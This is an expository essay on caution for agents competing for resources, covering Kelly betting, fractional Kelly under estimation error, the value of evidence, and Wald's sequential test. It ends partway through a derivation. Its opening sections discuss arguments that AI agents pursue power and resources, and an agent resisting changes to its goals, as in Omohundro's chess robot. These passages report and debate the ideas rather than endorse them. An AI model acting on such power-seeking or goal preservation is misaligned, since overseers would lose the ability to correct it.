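# Caution and growth: when epistemic humility pays for an agent competing for resources

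## Resources, growth and three kinds of caution

Epistemic humility means acting on the assumption that one's own beliefs or reasoning may be wrong. An agent can do this by staking less on what it believes, by checking more before it acts, or by keeping alternatives open. The agent may be a gambler, an investment fund, a firm or a piece of software, as long as it has beliefs and gains or loses resources through its choices. Humility prevents losses, but it also gives up gains. Money held back from a bet earns nothing when the bet wins, and a firm that runs one more trial of a product sells none of it in the meantime. Whether the losses prevented exceed the gains given up depends on how often and how badly the agent errs, and on what its rivals do while it hesitates.

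Researchers in several fields have worked on parts of this problem, mostly independently: betting theory, the statistics of when to stop sampling, the economics of markets and contests, and, more recently, the study of agents that can rewrite themselves.

### Why so many agents want resources

Resources are the standard example of an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps to achieve other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument for artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win games of chess. More computing power would improve its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it comes to want both. It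 also wants them soon, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using resources to verify the count, as long as it gave up nothing else it wanted by doing so. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument with an agent that uses up and produces resources as it acts across separate regions of a universe. In the model, a resource can add options but never removes one, so the agent takes any action that increases its resources unless its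 goals give it a specific reason not to.

Philosophers dispute how much this predicts, since an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to have. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that having a billionaire's fortune might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to seek one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. When he models an agent with randomly chosen desires, he finds a bias towards keeping later choices open but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three increasingly strong claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue them, and that these agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the leading defences, informal and mathematical, fail to establish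 the third claim, which the argument for an AI catastrophe needs. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the thesis. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers every prospect the other does and some more, and he proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose it. But real choices mostly open some options while closing others, and he also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will choose. He finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the thesis, with more predictive force where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than in a world of many rivals.

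This dispute matters less to the question of caution than it may seem, because many agents already compete for resources, whatever their reasons. Gallow's remark about the downsides of pursuing resources applies to them, and they still have to decide how much to risk and how fast to move.

### Humility as a value and humility that pays

Some agents might be humble because they value humility. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wants designers to build superintelligent AI that way. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he proposes systems that are humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning that they seek others' support before acting. His model of humility is a professor who knows far more about Kant than the undergraduates in the room but still allows that one of them may be right on a point of interpretation. His cautious agent often refrains from doing what it thinks best if acting would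 be disruptive. It takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and reassesses. Part of his reason is that when one person can bring about an outcome alone, a single dissenter can impose it on the 99% who think it worse.

The agent wants this kind of humility for its own sake, so it stays humble even when that means losing resources. An agent with quite different goals might behave just as humbly because humility is useful to it, and stop when it no longer is. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental motives for safe conduct because the conduct may change when circumstances do. The rest of the argument concerns instrumental humility, whose usefulness depends largely on growth.

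### Compounding

Resources often help an agent get more resources. A firm reinvests its profits, and a farmer sows part of the harvest. Gains then compound, so a small difference in growth rate becomes a large difference in resources over time.

Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one grows at 10% a period and the other at 9%. After 100 periods, the faster agent has multiplied its resources about 13,800 times and the slower one about 5,500 times. Although the slower agent keeps growing, its share of their combined resources falls from half to about 29% after 100 periods and about 1% after 500.

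Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so from here on "growth rate" means the average change per period in the logarithm of an agent's resources. The faster agent's growth rate is ln 1.10, or 0.0953, and the slower agent's is ln 1.09, or 0.0862. The difference of 0.0091 adds up, so after *t* periods the faster agent has e^(0.0091*t*) times the slower agent's resources. This ratio grows without limit, so the slower agent's share falls towards zero even as its resources keep growing.

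Logarithms also show whether resources grow or shrink over time, which ordinary averages can get wrong. Suppose an agent alternates between gaining 50% in one period and losing 40% in the next. Its average return is +5%, but 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it loses a tenth of its resources every two periods. After 100 periods it has about half of one percent of what it started with. Its growth rate is −0.053, which correctly indicates a decline. Over a long enough run, whichever of two agents has the higher growth rate ends up with nearly all the resources, though whether an agent ought to maximize its growth rate is a separate question.

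An agent is not necessarily worse off when its share of resources shrinks. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that anyone who names a topping gets it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one gets its way only if the others cannot prevent it, so its size relative to theirs matters.

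### What a wrong belief costs

The growth rate measures how much an agent loses by holding wrong beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and a bookmaker returns twice the stake on a winning bet on either side. On every toss, an agent bets all its resources, dividing them between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it believes. Betting on both sides has the same effect as holding money back, so an agent with 100 that bets 60 on heads and 40 on tails ends up with the same amount as if it had bet 20 on heads and kept 80.

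If the agent believes the truth, heads multiplies its resources by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. Its growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020, roughly 2% a toss. No other division does better. (The fraction that maximizes growth when the agent knows the odds is the Kelly stake, here 20%.)

If the agent instead believes that heads has probability 0.7, heads multiplies its resources by 1.4 and tails by 0.6, so its growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6, or about −0.002. The agent slowly goes broke betting on heads, even though it is right that the coin favours heads.

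The difference between the two growth rates, about 0.023, is the relative entropy: the growth lost per period by betting on a wrong probability distribution instead of the true one. For a coin with true probability *p* and believed probability *q*, the formula is

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. An agent that takes the coin to be fair loses 0.020 a toss, which is all the available growth, so its resources stay constant. An agent that believes 0.9 loses 0.31, so its resources shrink by about a quarter per toss. Errors of ten points in either direction reduce growth by nearly the same amount here, but the loss rises steeply as overconfidence grows.

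When agents compete, these losses reduce their share of the total resources. Suppose one agent believes the probability of heads is 0.7, another believes it is 0.6, and they start with equal resources. If 60 of the next 100 tosses come up heads, the overconfident agent ends up with a little under a tenth of their joint resources. Because of its ten-point error, it fell behind by more than twice as much per period as the slower agent above, which grew at 9% instead of 10%.

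### Ruin

At *q* = 1 the formula gives infinity. An agent that is certain of heads bets everything on heads, and the first tails leaves it with nothing, which is ruin, a loss from which it cannot recover.

A large loss sets an agent back for a finite time. An agent that loses 90% of its resources and then grows at 10% a period recovers in about 24 periods. If it loses 99%, it needs about 48. Each further factor of ten adds another 24 periods, which a patient agent can wait out. An agent with no resources can never recover, because 10% growth on zero is still zero. An agent can also be ruined well before its resources reach zero, as when creditors close a fund that still owns assets. Tarsney describes the extreme case in terms of options: a destroyed agent's only remaining strategy is to do nothing.

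An agent's expected resources can stay high even when it will probably lose everything. Suppose that, of the earlier agents growing at 10% and 9%, the faster one earns its extra point by running a 1% chance, every period, of losing everything. Its expected resources still multiply by 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089 a period, almost the same as the slower agent's 1.09. But the chance that it still has anything is about 37% after 100 periods and 0.7% after 500. The expected value stays high because of the few histories in which it escaped every time, and in nearly all the others the slower agent ends up with everything. Giving up a point of growth is therefore a serious disadvantage against a rival that runs no such risk, but well worth it against one that does.

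### Three ways to be careful

**Smaller stakes** limit the damage when an agent overrates a bet. If the agent that believes heads has probability 0.7 bets as if the figure were 0.6, it halves its net stake. This lowers its growth by about 0.022 per toss if 0.7 was right, and raises it by about 0.023 if the true probability was 0.6. These amounts are nearly equal, so whether to bet less depends on how likely the agent is to have overrated its chances. Smaller stakes do nothing to uncover a mistake, and an agent whose beliefs were sound gives up growth on every bet.

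**More evidence before acting** guards against a false belief that further investigation would have corrected. The agent gives up time and any other resources the investigation uses. A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney explains that an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. But information is seldom free. Bostrom points to the time and effort of acquiring knowledge and the burden of storing and processing it. He gives the sea squirt as an example of a creature that economizes on these. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

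A delay differs from a permanently lower growth rate. If an agent studies for ten periods while an initially equal rival grows at 10% per period, the agent starts growing with about 28% of their joint resources. It keeps that share indefinitely if the two then grow at the same rate, and catches up if the study taught it to grow faster. This assumes the agent can still grow after the delay. In Bostrom's example of a late starter, competitors have already secured everything within reach.

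**Checks on changes to oneself** guard against damage to the agent's own judgement or goals. A firm that can rewrite its investment rules, or a program that can rewrite its code, can set up a gate, a test that a proposed change must pass before the agent adopts it. The gate delays good changes and wrongly rejects some of them. Those losses compound because, as Omohundro notes, an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits for the rest of its life. If a gate wrongly rejects an upgrade that would have raised growth from 9% to 10%, the agent suffers the full loss calculated above.

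Accepting a harmful self-modification can be worse than losing a bet. Smaller stakes and more data help little if the change corrupts the routine that sets the stakes and interprets the data. The altered agent will also judge the next change, and it may see nothing to repair. A change of goals is the extreme case. Omohundro's chess robot would resist a modification that made it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals in this way. But if the robot does judge the change by its current goals, losing them can amount to ruin even if it keeps all its resources.

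## How much to stake when the odds are uncertain

The Kelly stake is named after John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who published the method for calculating it in 1956. The method requires the true probability of winning, but most agents have only an estimate. Many bettors and investors therefore stake less than the method prescribes, though theorists disagree about whether uncertainty alone is a reason to do so.

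### The Kelly stake

Suppose an agent stakes a fraction *f* of its resources on an even-money bet, one whose profit equals the stake. A win multiplies its resources by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies them by 1 − *f*. If it wins with probability *p*, its growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The best stake lies at the top of this curve, where the slope is zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

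Multiplying out gives *p*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*)(1 + *f*), so *f* = 2*p* − 1. This is the Kelly stake. It is 20% when *p* is 0.60, as with the coin above, and 10% when *p* is 0.55. An agent certain of winning would stake everything, and one with an even chance or worse would stake nothing.

For bets at other odds, let *q* be the break-even probability, the chance of winning at which the bet makes no profit on average. It is one half at even money, and one quarter if a winning bet returns four times the stake. The Kelly stake is then (p − q)/(1 − q), which is how far *p* lies along the way from *q* to 1. An agent that gives the four-for-one bet a 0.625 probability of winning stakes half its resources, because 0.625 is halfway from 0.25 to 1.

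### What overbetting costs

Growth changes little near the Kelly stake but falls faster and faster beyond it. These are the growth rates for an even-money bet with a true probability of 0.60:

| Stake | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per round | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.2% | −8.5% |

Staking twice the Kelly amount eliminates growth. The coin bettor that believed the probability was 0.7 did this, with a net stake of 40%.

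Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions under uncertainty*, use an approximation that explains the shape. It holds for small stakes and for probabilities near one half. Let δ be the agent's edge, the amount by which *p* exceeds one half. A stake of *a* then gives a growth rate of about

2aδ − a²/2.

The first term is the expected profit. The second is the growth lost to fluctuation, which arises because a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel out. Profit rises in proportion to the stake, but this loss rises with the square of the stake and eventually exceeds the profit. Growth peaks at a = 2δ, the Kelly stake, and returns to zero at a = 4δ. An agent that stakes *k* times the Kelly stake gets 2k − k² times the maximum growth, which is three quarters of the maximum at either half or one and a half times the Kelly stake,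 and zero at twice the Kelly stake.

Betting a fixed part of the Kelly stake, such as half, is called fractional Kelly. Half Kelly and one-and-a-half Kelly grow equally fast in the approximation, but the larger stake brings much bigger swings. With a 30% stake, two losses in a row halve the agent's resources. With a 20% stake it takes about three, and with 10% between six and seven. SimonM (2021) points out in the LessWrong post *Never Go Full Kelly* that a coin with a 60% chance of heads produces three tails in a row about once every 24 tosses. Anyone who minds such swings has a reason to bet less even when the odds are known, and the economist Paul Samuelson denied that investors should maximize growth at all. For now, though, suppose that the agent wants only growth.

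### When the estimate is wrong

An agent believes that an even-money bet has a probability of 0.60. It can stake the full 20% or half of that. Its growth depends on the true probability:

| True probability | Full stake (20%) | Half stake (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.0% | −0.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.65 | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Suppose an agent puts its chance of winning an even-money bet at 0.6, which makes its Kelly stake 20% of its resources. If the estimate is right, staking only 10% reduces its growth by about a quarter. If the true probability is 0.55, the Kelly stake is 10%, and staking 20% produces almost no growth. An agent that thinks the two probabilities equally likely can expect about the same growth from either stake, and slightly more from staking 15%, the Kelly stake for the average probability of 0.575.

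Small errors in estimating the odds reduce growth only slightly. Aldous and Bruss show that if an agent's estimate of its edge δ is off by ξ and it stakes according to that estimate, its growth is about 2(δ² − ξ²), so the loss grows with the square of the error. With an edge of ten points, an error of one point reduces the available growth by about 1%, five points by 25%, and ten points by 100%.

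In this formula, overestimates and underestimates reduce growth by about the same amount until the agent underestimates its edge so badly that it declines to bet. Beyond that point it loses only the growth it passes up, whereas the loss from overestimating has no limit. If the true probability is 0.60, an agent that believes it is 0.45 doesn't bet and has zero growth, while one that believes it is 0.75 stakes half its resources and shrinks by about 3.4% a round.

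### The case for shrinking the stake

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, show that an agent's errors do not cancel out even when they go in both directions. They show that a "plug-in" bettor, which puts its estimate into the Kelly formula as though it were the truth, would do better to multiply the resulting stake by some factor below one. The reduced stakes beat the unadjusted ones in a simulation and on tennis betting data.

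Suppose the true probability is 0.60 and the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65. It stakes 10% or 30%, and its growth averages 1.49%. If it cuts both stakes by a fifth, to 8% and 24%, growth averages 1.61%. The cut lowers growth by 0.22 percentage points when the estimate is 0.55, because that stake was already too small, but raises it by 0.45 points when the estimate is 0.65.

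An agent stakes more when it overestimates its chance of winning, so a proportional cut takes most from the bets that were too large. This accounts for most of the gain. SimonM instead explains the result by the shape of the growth curve, which penalizes overbetting more than underbetting. That asymmetry is slight near the peak, where stakes of 10% and 30% earn nearly the same in this example. A fixed cap on the stake is cruder than a proportional cut because it trims only the largest bets. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes it as probably the most common safeguard among bettors.

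The approximation from Aldous and Bruss also shows how much to shrink. Suppose the agent's errors average zero and have standard deviation σ, and it stakes *k* times its estimated Kelly stake, taking the other side of the bet when it estimates a probability below one half. Its average growth is then

4kδ² − 2k²(δ² + σ²),

which is greatest at

k = δ²/(δ² + σ²).

SimonM gives the same rule in a different form, 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), where SR is the edge divided by its standard deviation. An agent whose typical error is as large as its edge should bet half Kelly, and one whose error is a quarter of its edge should bet about 94%. Steven Morse's *Fractional Kelly* gets matching results from a numerical version of Baker and McHale's calculation. With a true probability of 0.7, the best fraction is about one half when the standard deviation is 0.2 and nearly full Kelly when it is 0.05.

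This rule is difficult to use in practice because it depends on δ, the true edge, which the agent does not know. That may be why Aldous and Bruss, in preliminary work on the same problem, found it hard to improve on the plug-in bettor.

### Demski's objection

In the comments on SimonM's post, the researcher Abram Demski argued that uncertainty about a probability gives an agent no reason to bet less than Kelly, because the probability already includes that uncertainty. An agent that thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65 expects to win 60% of the time, and so does an agent that is sure it is 0.60. Both have the same chance of winning this bet, so they should stake the same.

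The growth formula bears him out. For a fixed stake, growth is linear in *p*, so averaging it over everything *p* might be gives the growth at the average *p*:

E[g(f)] = E[p] ln(1 + f) + (1 − E[p]) ln(1 − f).

In the table above, the full stake earns 0.0% at 0.55 and 4.0% at 0.65, an average of 2.0%. The half stake earns 0.5% and 2.5%, an average of 1.5%. Each average equals that stake's growth at 0.60, so the full stake is still better. The choice depends only on the mean of the agent's beliefs, not on their spread.

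Repeated bets do not change this, because log growth adds up from one round to the next. Browne and Whitt find in *Portfolio choice and Bayesian Kelly criterion* that an agent that learns the odds as it bets does best by setting each stake by the posterior mean, the average probability given the results so far. The agent that starts out undecided between 0.55 and 0.65 stakes 20% on the first round. A win raises its mean to about 0.604 and its stake to 20.8%, and a loss lowers them to about 0.594 and 18.8%. The remaining uncertainty affects how far each result moves the mean, but the agent does not separately reduce its stake to allow for it.

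Chu, Wu and Swartz (2018) also treat the choice of stake as a Bayesian problem, and in the cases they study the resulting stakes are below Kelly. But their results depend heavily on the loss function, the rule for how much an error in the stake counts. If the loss is forgone log growth, the answer is the same as Demski's.

### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

Both calculations are correct, but the example for Baker and McHale fixed the true probability at 0.60 and averaged over possible estimates, while Demski's fixed the estimate at 0.60 and averaged over possible true probabilities. An agent about to bet is in Demski's situation, because it has one estimate and does not know the true probability. Demski accused SimonM of optimizing from a "God's-eye view", in which the true probability is already known. Morse had a similar misgiving about Baker and McHale's method, which seemed to him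 neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist.

But Demski's argument requires the agent's estimates to be *calibrated*, meaning that bets it rates at 0.60, for example, win 60% of the time on average. Aldous and Bruss distinguish this from being *unbiased*, which means that for bets with a given true probability, the estimates average out to that probability. They consider the two properties nearly equivalent when errors are small. In betting, however, edges are usually small too, so a small error may be as large as the edge.

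Suppose an agent looks at many even-money bets whose true probabilities of winning are normally distributed around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its estimates are unbiased, but its errors also have a standard deviation of 0.05. A bet it rates at 0.60 could be a 0.55 that it has overrated or a 0.65 that it has underrated. Bets at 0.55 are much more common, so it has probably overrated this one, and the average true probability of the bets it rates at 0.60 is only 0.55. The plug-in bettor stakes 20% of its wealth on each of these bets and earns about nothing. If it staked half as much, it would earn half a percent a round.

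A Bayesian agent that knew all this would adjust its raw estimate of 0.60 for its record of errors and believe 0.55. It would then stake 10%, which is full Kelly on 0.55 and half Kelly on 0.60, so SimonM's advice and Demski's lead to the same bet.

In general, if the true edges have standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation σ, the agent should multiply each estimated edge by τ²/(τ² + σ²). This is the earlier rule for *k*, but it replaces the unknown edge on a particular bet with the typical size of an edge, which the agent can estimate from its past bets.

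SimonM replied that he had assumed calibrated estimates all along. If so, Demski is right and the deduction is a mistake, because calibrated estimates already include it. SimonM's argument applies to raw estimates, such as those from a regression or a first guess. An agent that shrinks its estimate and then also shrinks its stake corrects twice for the same uncertainty.

### The market's odds

SimonM also argued that a forecaster giving every sports match a 50% chance may be perfectly calibrated, yet should not bet. Demski agreed, but said this was because other people know more about sport. Such a forecaster is right on average over all matches, but not over the bets it will be offered, because those come from better-informed people.

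An agent can allow for this by averaging its own probability with the one implied by the odds. Let *k* be the weight on its own view, so that its revised probability is kp + (1 − k)q. Substituting this into the Kelly formula gives

(kp + (1 − k)q − q)/(1 − q) = k(p − q)/(1 − q),

which is exactly *k* times the original stake, as Morse shows. A fractional Kelly bettor is thus placing full Kelly bets on a belief partway between its own and the market's. SimonM accepted this description, and his guide to choosing *k* follows from it. Half Kelly suits an agent that knows as much as the market but knows different things. An agent that knows nothing the market has missed should not bet.

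SimonM quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on how he would combine a forecast with betting odds shortly before an American presidential election. If the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave a candidate 90% and the market gave 62%, he would settle on about 80%. That gives the forecast a weight of about 0.64 and reduces the Kelly stake from 74% of his money to 47%. If the two sources instead favoured opposite candidates at 62% each, he would treat the race as even.

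In his post *Kelly Bet or Update?*, Demski at first rejected fractional Kelly as a response to self-doubt. He imagined trusting a betting model only 90% and multiplying its probabilities by 0.9. This turns 0.55 into 0.495, which rules out an even-money bet, whereas a fractional Kelly bettor never refuses a bet that a full Kelly bettor would take. A commenter, Liam Donovan, replied that if the model is wrong, the natural fallback is the market's probability, not zero. With 10% of the weight on the market's 0.50, the estimate becomes 0.545 and the stake falls only from 10% to 9% of the bankroll. Demski accepted the correction and concluded that someone who bets quarter Kelly for this reason is giving their own view a weight of only 25%, and should ask whether they trust it that little or are simply afraid of losing.

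Averaging is not always the right way to combine two opinions. In another of SimonM's examples, one investigator thinks it 40% likely that Bob is the killer because of a bloody sock, and a second thinks it 20% likely because of an overheard conversation. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and only 5% of such suspects are guilty, the combined probability is about 76%, well above either estimate. A bettor who sees only the market's price often cannot tell what evidence lies behind it, and so cannot always tell whether to average that price with its own estimate.

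### When shrinking goes too far

In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) compared several kinds of caution on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse. He estimated each horse's chances by regression, split the races into five samples of 1,200, and simulated a bettor who started each sample with 500. When the bettor treated the estimates as exact, full Kelly finished with an average of 1,039 and half Kelly with 743, less than half the profit. When Metel replaced each estimate with its average over the uncertainty in the regression, the average final amount was 1,044. This adjustment changed the probabilities by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average, so it hardly affected the bets.

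Half Kelly probably did badly because Metel's regression already included the probabilities implied by the final betting odds, so half Kelly in effect counted them twice. Five samples from one racecourse cannot settle how much to shrink in general, but the result is what we would expect from the argument above.

The method that did best in Metel's test was cautious in a more selective way. It chose stakes to maximize the growth that the bettor could count on with high probability, given the uncertainty in the regression. Its strictest version, which set that probability at 99%, finished with 1,244. It bet on only about half as many races as full Kelly, staked more on each, and wagered 15% less in total. Fractional Kelly cuts every stake by the same proportion, however good the evidence for each bet, whereas this method dropped many bets altogether.

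Caution about rare disasters can stop an agent from betting at all. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, compare stakes calculated from a theoretical distribution of outcomes with those calculated from a sample of it. If the theoretical distribution sets no limit on the size of a loss, every stake, however small, carries some chance of ruin. Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the Kelly stake is zero. A finite sample contains no infinite loss, so an agent that relies on it will take bets for which the theoretical stake is zero. They call some of these bets "golden" opportunities, which is fair if the extreme losses exist only in the formula. If such losses can really happen, the agent may have no record of one before it is ruined.

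### Hedging the estimate

An agent can also protect itself against a wrong estimate by dividing its resources between strategies that would profit from opposite errors. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, analyze this approach for an investor who can hold a stock, a bond and put options, which give the right to sell the stock at a fixed price and so gain value when it falls. They use "estimation risk" to mean the risk of choosing a poor portfolio because of errors in the estimates used to choose it. In their model, the stock rises or falls by a fixed factor each period, and the investor may be wrong about the size of these moves.

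When the investor has the right figures, options add nothing, because a suitable mix of stock and bond gives exactly the same returns. When the figures are wrong, a portfolio that buys options beats the ordinary Kelly portfolio if the market moves more than the investor expected, and one that sells options beats it if the market moves less. The investor does not know which error it has made, so it puts part of its money in each and leaves both to grow. Lillo and colleagues prove that the combination's long-run growth rate equals that of the better portfolio and is never lower than that of ordinary Kelly.

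The proof relies on compounding. An investor that splits its money equally between the two portfolios always has at least half of what it would have had by putting everything in the better one. Its log resources are therefore lower by at most ln 2, or 0.69, however long it continues. Spread over 300 periods, that is at most 0.0023 a period, but over five periods it can be as much as 0.14. In the simulations, the split portfolio matched the better of its two parts after 300 periods but not after five. By contrast, a fractional Kelly bettor whose estimate was right gives up growth in every period.

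The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Each move of the stock must be independent of the last and have the same distribution, and the investor must be able to borrow and sell short without limit. The options must also sell at the price that would be fair if the investor's figures were right. If the stock then moves more or less than those figures imply, the options were underpriced or overpriced, and one of the two portfolios profits from the difference. The hedge therefore works only if option prices reflect the same mistake the investor made.

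## How long to gather evidence before acting

An agent that distrusts its estimate can bet less on it or gather more evidence before betting. While it gathers evidence, its resources grow slowly or not at all.

For example, a firm with no rivals for now might have to choose between two designs for its only product. It can run trials in which one customer at a time picks the design they prefer. Either 55% of customers prefer design A or 45% do, and the firm thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Choosing the less popular design would lower its log resources by 2, leaving it with about 14% of the resources it would otherwise have had.

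### Free evidence

If the trials cost nothing, the firm should run as many as it can. This follows from I. J. Good's theorem, published in 1967, that free evidence never lowers expected utility. His proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, compares two quantities. Suppose the agent can choose one of several acts A₁, A₂, … now, or first learn which of the results E₁, E₂, … has occurred. By its present probabilities, learning first is worth

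Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ),

and choosing now is worth

maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

The first expression is an average of maxima, because the agent picks the best act for each result, while the second is the maximum of an average, because one act has to serve for all results. The first is never smaller, since the informed agent could still pick that one act every time. It is larger unless the same act is best whatever the result.

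With no trials, the firm has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong design, so its expected loss is 1 unit. One trial lowers the chance of error to 45% and the expected loss to 0.9 units. A second trial doesn't lower them further, because if the second customer agrees with the first, the firm keeps its choice, and if not, the results are tied and the firm can only guess. A third trial can break the tie, which lowers the chance of error to 42.5%.

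The theorem concerns what the agent expects given its own beliefs. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, and that she also gave a version about actual winnings. Over a series of bets, a better-informed bettor wins at least as much as a worse-informed one if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, but this is not guaranteed if its beliefs are badly calibrated.

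Good also assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act, and that learning a result does not change what the acts are worth. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that is itself uncertain. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives cases in which the theorem fails. In one, a reader spoils a crime novel by looking up the villain. In another, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts the agent will take. Someone then offers the agent a note that has a 90% chance of naming the right box. An agent that trusts the psychologist expects to get the whole dollar if it chooses without the note, but only 90 cents on average if it reads the note, because it would then follow the note's advice.

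Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a standard reply to such cases, that they all involve a hidden cost of learning. That reply fits the spoiled novel better than the note. Good required "that the cost is negligible", but for most agents that compete for resources the main cost is obvious, since they don't grow while they run trials.

### Wald's sequential test

The firm could fix the number of trials in advance, but then it would often go on testing after the answer was clear. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a better method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It tells the agent after each observation whether to stop. For an error rate of 5% in either direction, it works like this:

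1. Start with a ratio of 1. This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far if 55% of customers prefer A, divided by their probability if 45% do.
2. When a customer prefers A, multiply the ratio by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. When a customer prefers B, divide it by the same number.
3. Stop and choose A if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. Stop and choose B if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise, run another trial.

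Suppose two bettors start with equal resources and bet on each customer's preference at even money, dividing everything they have between A and B in proportion to how likely they think each is. One thinks the probability that a customer prefers A is 0.55, and the other thinks it is 0.45. The likelihood ratio is the first bettor's resources divided by the second's, so Wald's test ends when one of them is 19 times as rich as the other.

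To find how long this takes, work with the logarithm of the ratio. Each customer moves it up or down by ln 1.22, or 0.2007, and the test ends at +2.94 or −2.94. If 55% of customers prefer A, the average movement per trial is

0.55 × 0.2007 − 0.45 × 0.2007 = 0.0201.

Each trial moves the log ratio by an average of 0.0201 toward the true hypothesis. This is the relative entropy D(0.55‖0.45), which is also the growth that the mistaken bettor loses per round, so errors that would lose money faster are also detected faster. When the test ends, the log ratio is +2.94 with probability 0.95 and −2.94 with probability 0.05, an average of 2.65. The test therefore takes an average of about 2.65/0.0201, or 132, trials.

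For an error rate of 0.5%, the ratio has to reach 199, whose logarithm is 5.29, and the same calculation gives about 261 trials. The firm makes a tenth as many errors but takes about twice as long to decide. The error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the ratio at which the firm stops, while the time depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 115 trials.

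These figures are slightly too low, because Wald's approximation assumes that the ratio lands exactly on the boundary. The ratio depends only on one design's lead over the other, which changes in whole customers. The firm stops at a lead of 15, after about 136 trials on average, or at a lead of 27, after about 268.

If the firm fixed the number of trials in advance, it would need about 270 for an error rate of 5% and about 660 for 0.5%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

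That proof doesn't cover the case where both hypotheses are false. If customers are evenly divided, the lead drifts in neither direction, and the firm needs 225 trials on average to reach a lead of 15 and 729 to reach a lead of 27. It therefore tests longest when the choice matters least, and in the stricter case the fixed 660 trials would have been better. Small differences also take many trials to detect, because the lead drifts only slowly. If the two possibilities were 51% and 49%, an error rate of 5% would take about 3,300 trials.

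### When more checking pays

Let *g* be the growth the firm gives up per trial and *L* the loss from a wrong choice, both in log units. Extra checking pays if

g × (extra trials) < L × (reduction in the chance of error).

Going from a 5% to a 0.5% chance of error saves 0.045 × 2 = 0.09 units and takes about 129 more trials. The firm breaks even when it gives up 0.09/129, or about 0.07%, per trial. Here is the same calculation for each step, starting from a guess:

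| Chance of error | Average trials | Expected loss saved by this step | Break-even growth per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – | – |
| 5% | 132 | 0.90 | 0.68% |
| 0.5% | 261 | 0.09 | 0.07% |
| 0.05% | 378 | 0.009 | 0.008% |

Each tenfold reduction in the chance of error takes about as long as the one before it but saves only a tenth as much. Although each reduction takes few extra trials, the added reliability soon stops being worth the time.

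The rule also gives the best place to stop. When the chance of error ε is small, the number of trials is about ln(1/ε)/D, where D is the relative entropy of 0.0201. Setting the cost of a slightly longer test equal to what it saves gives

ε ≈ g/(LD).

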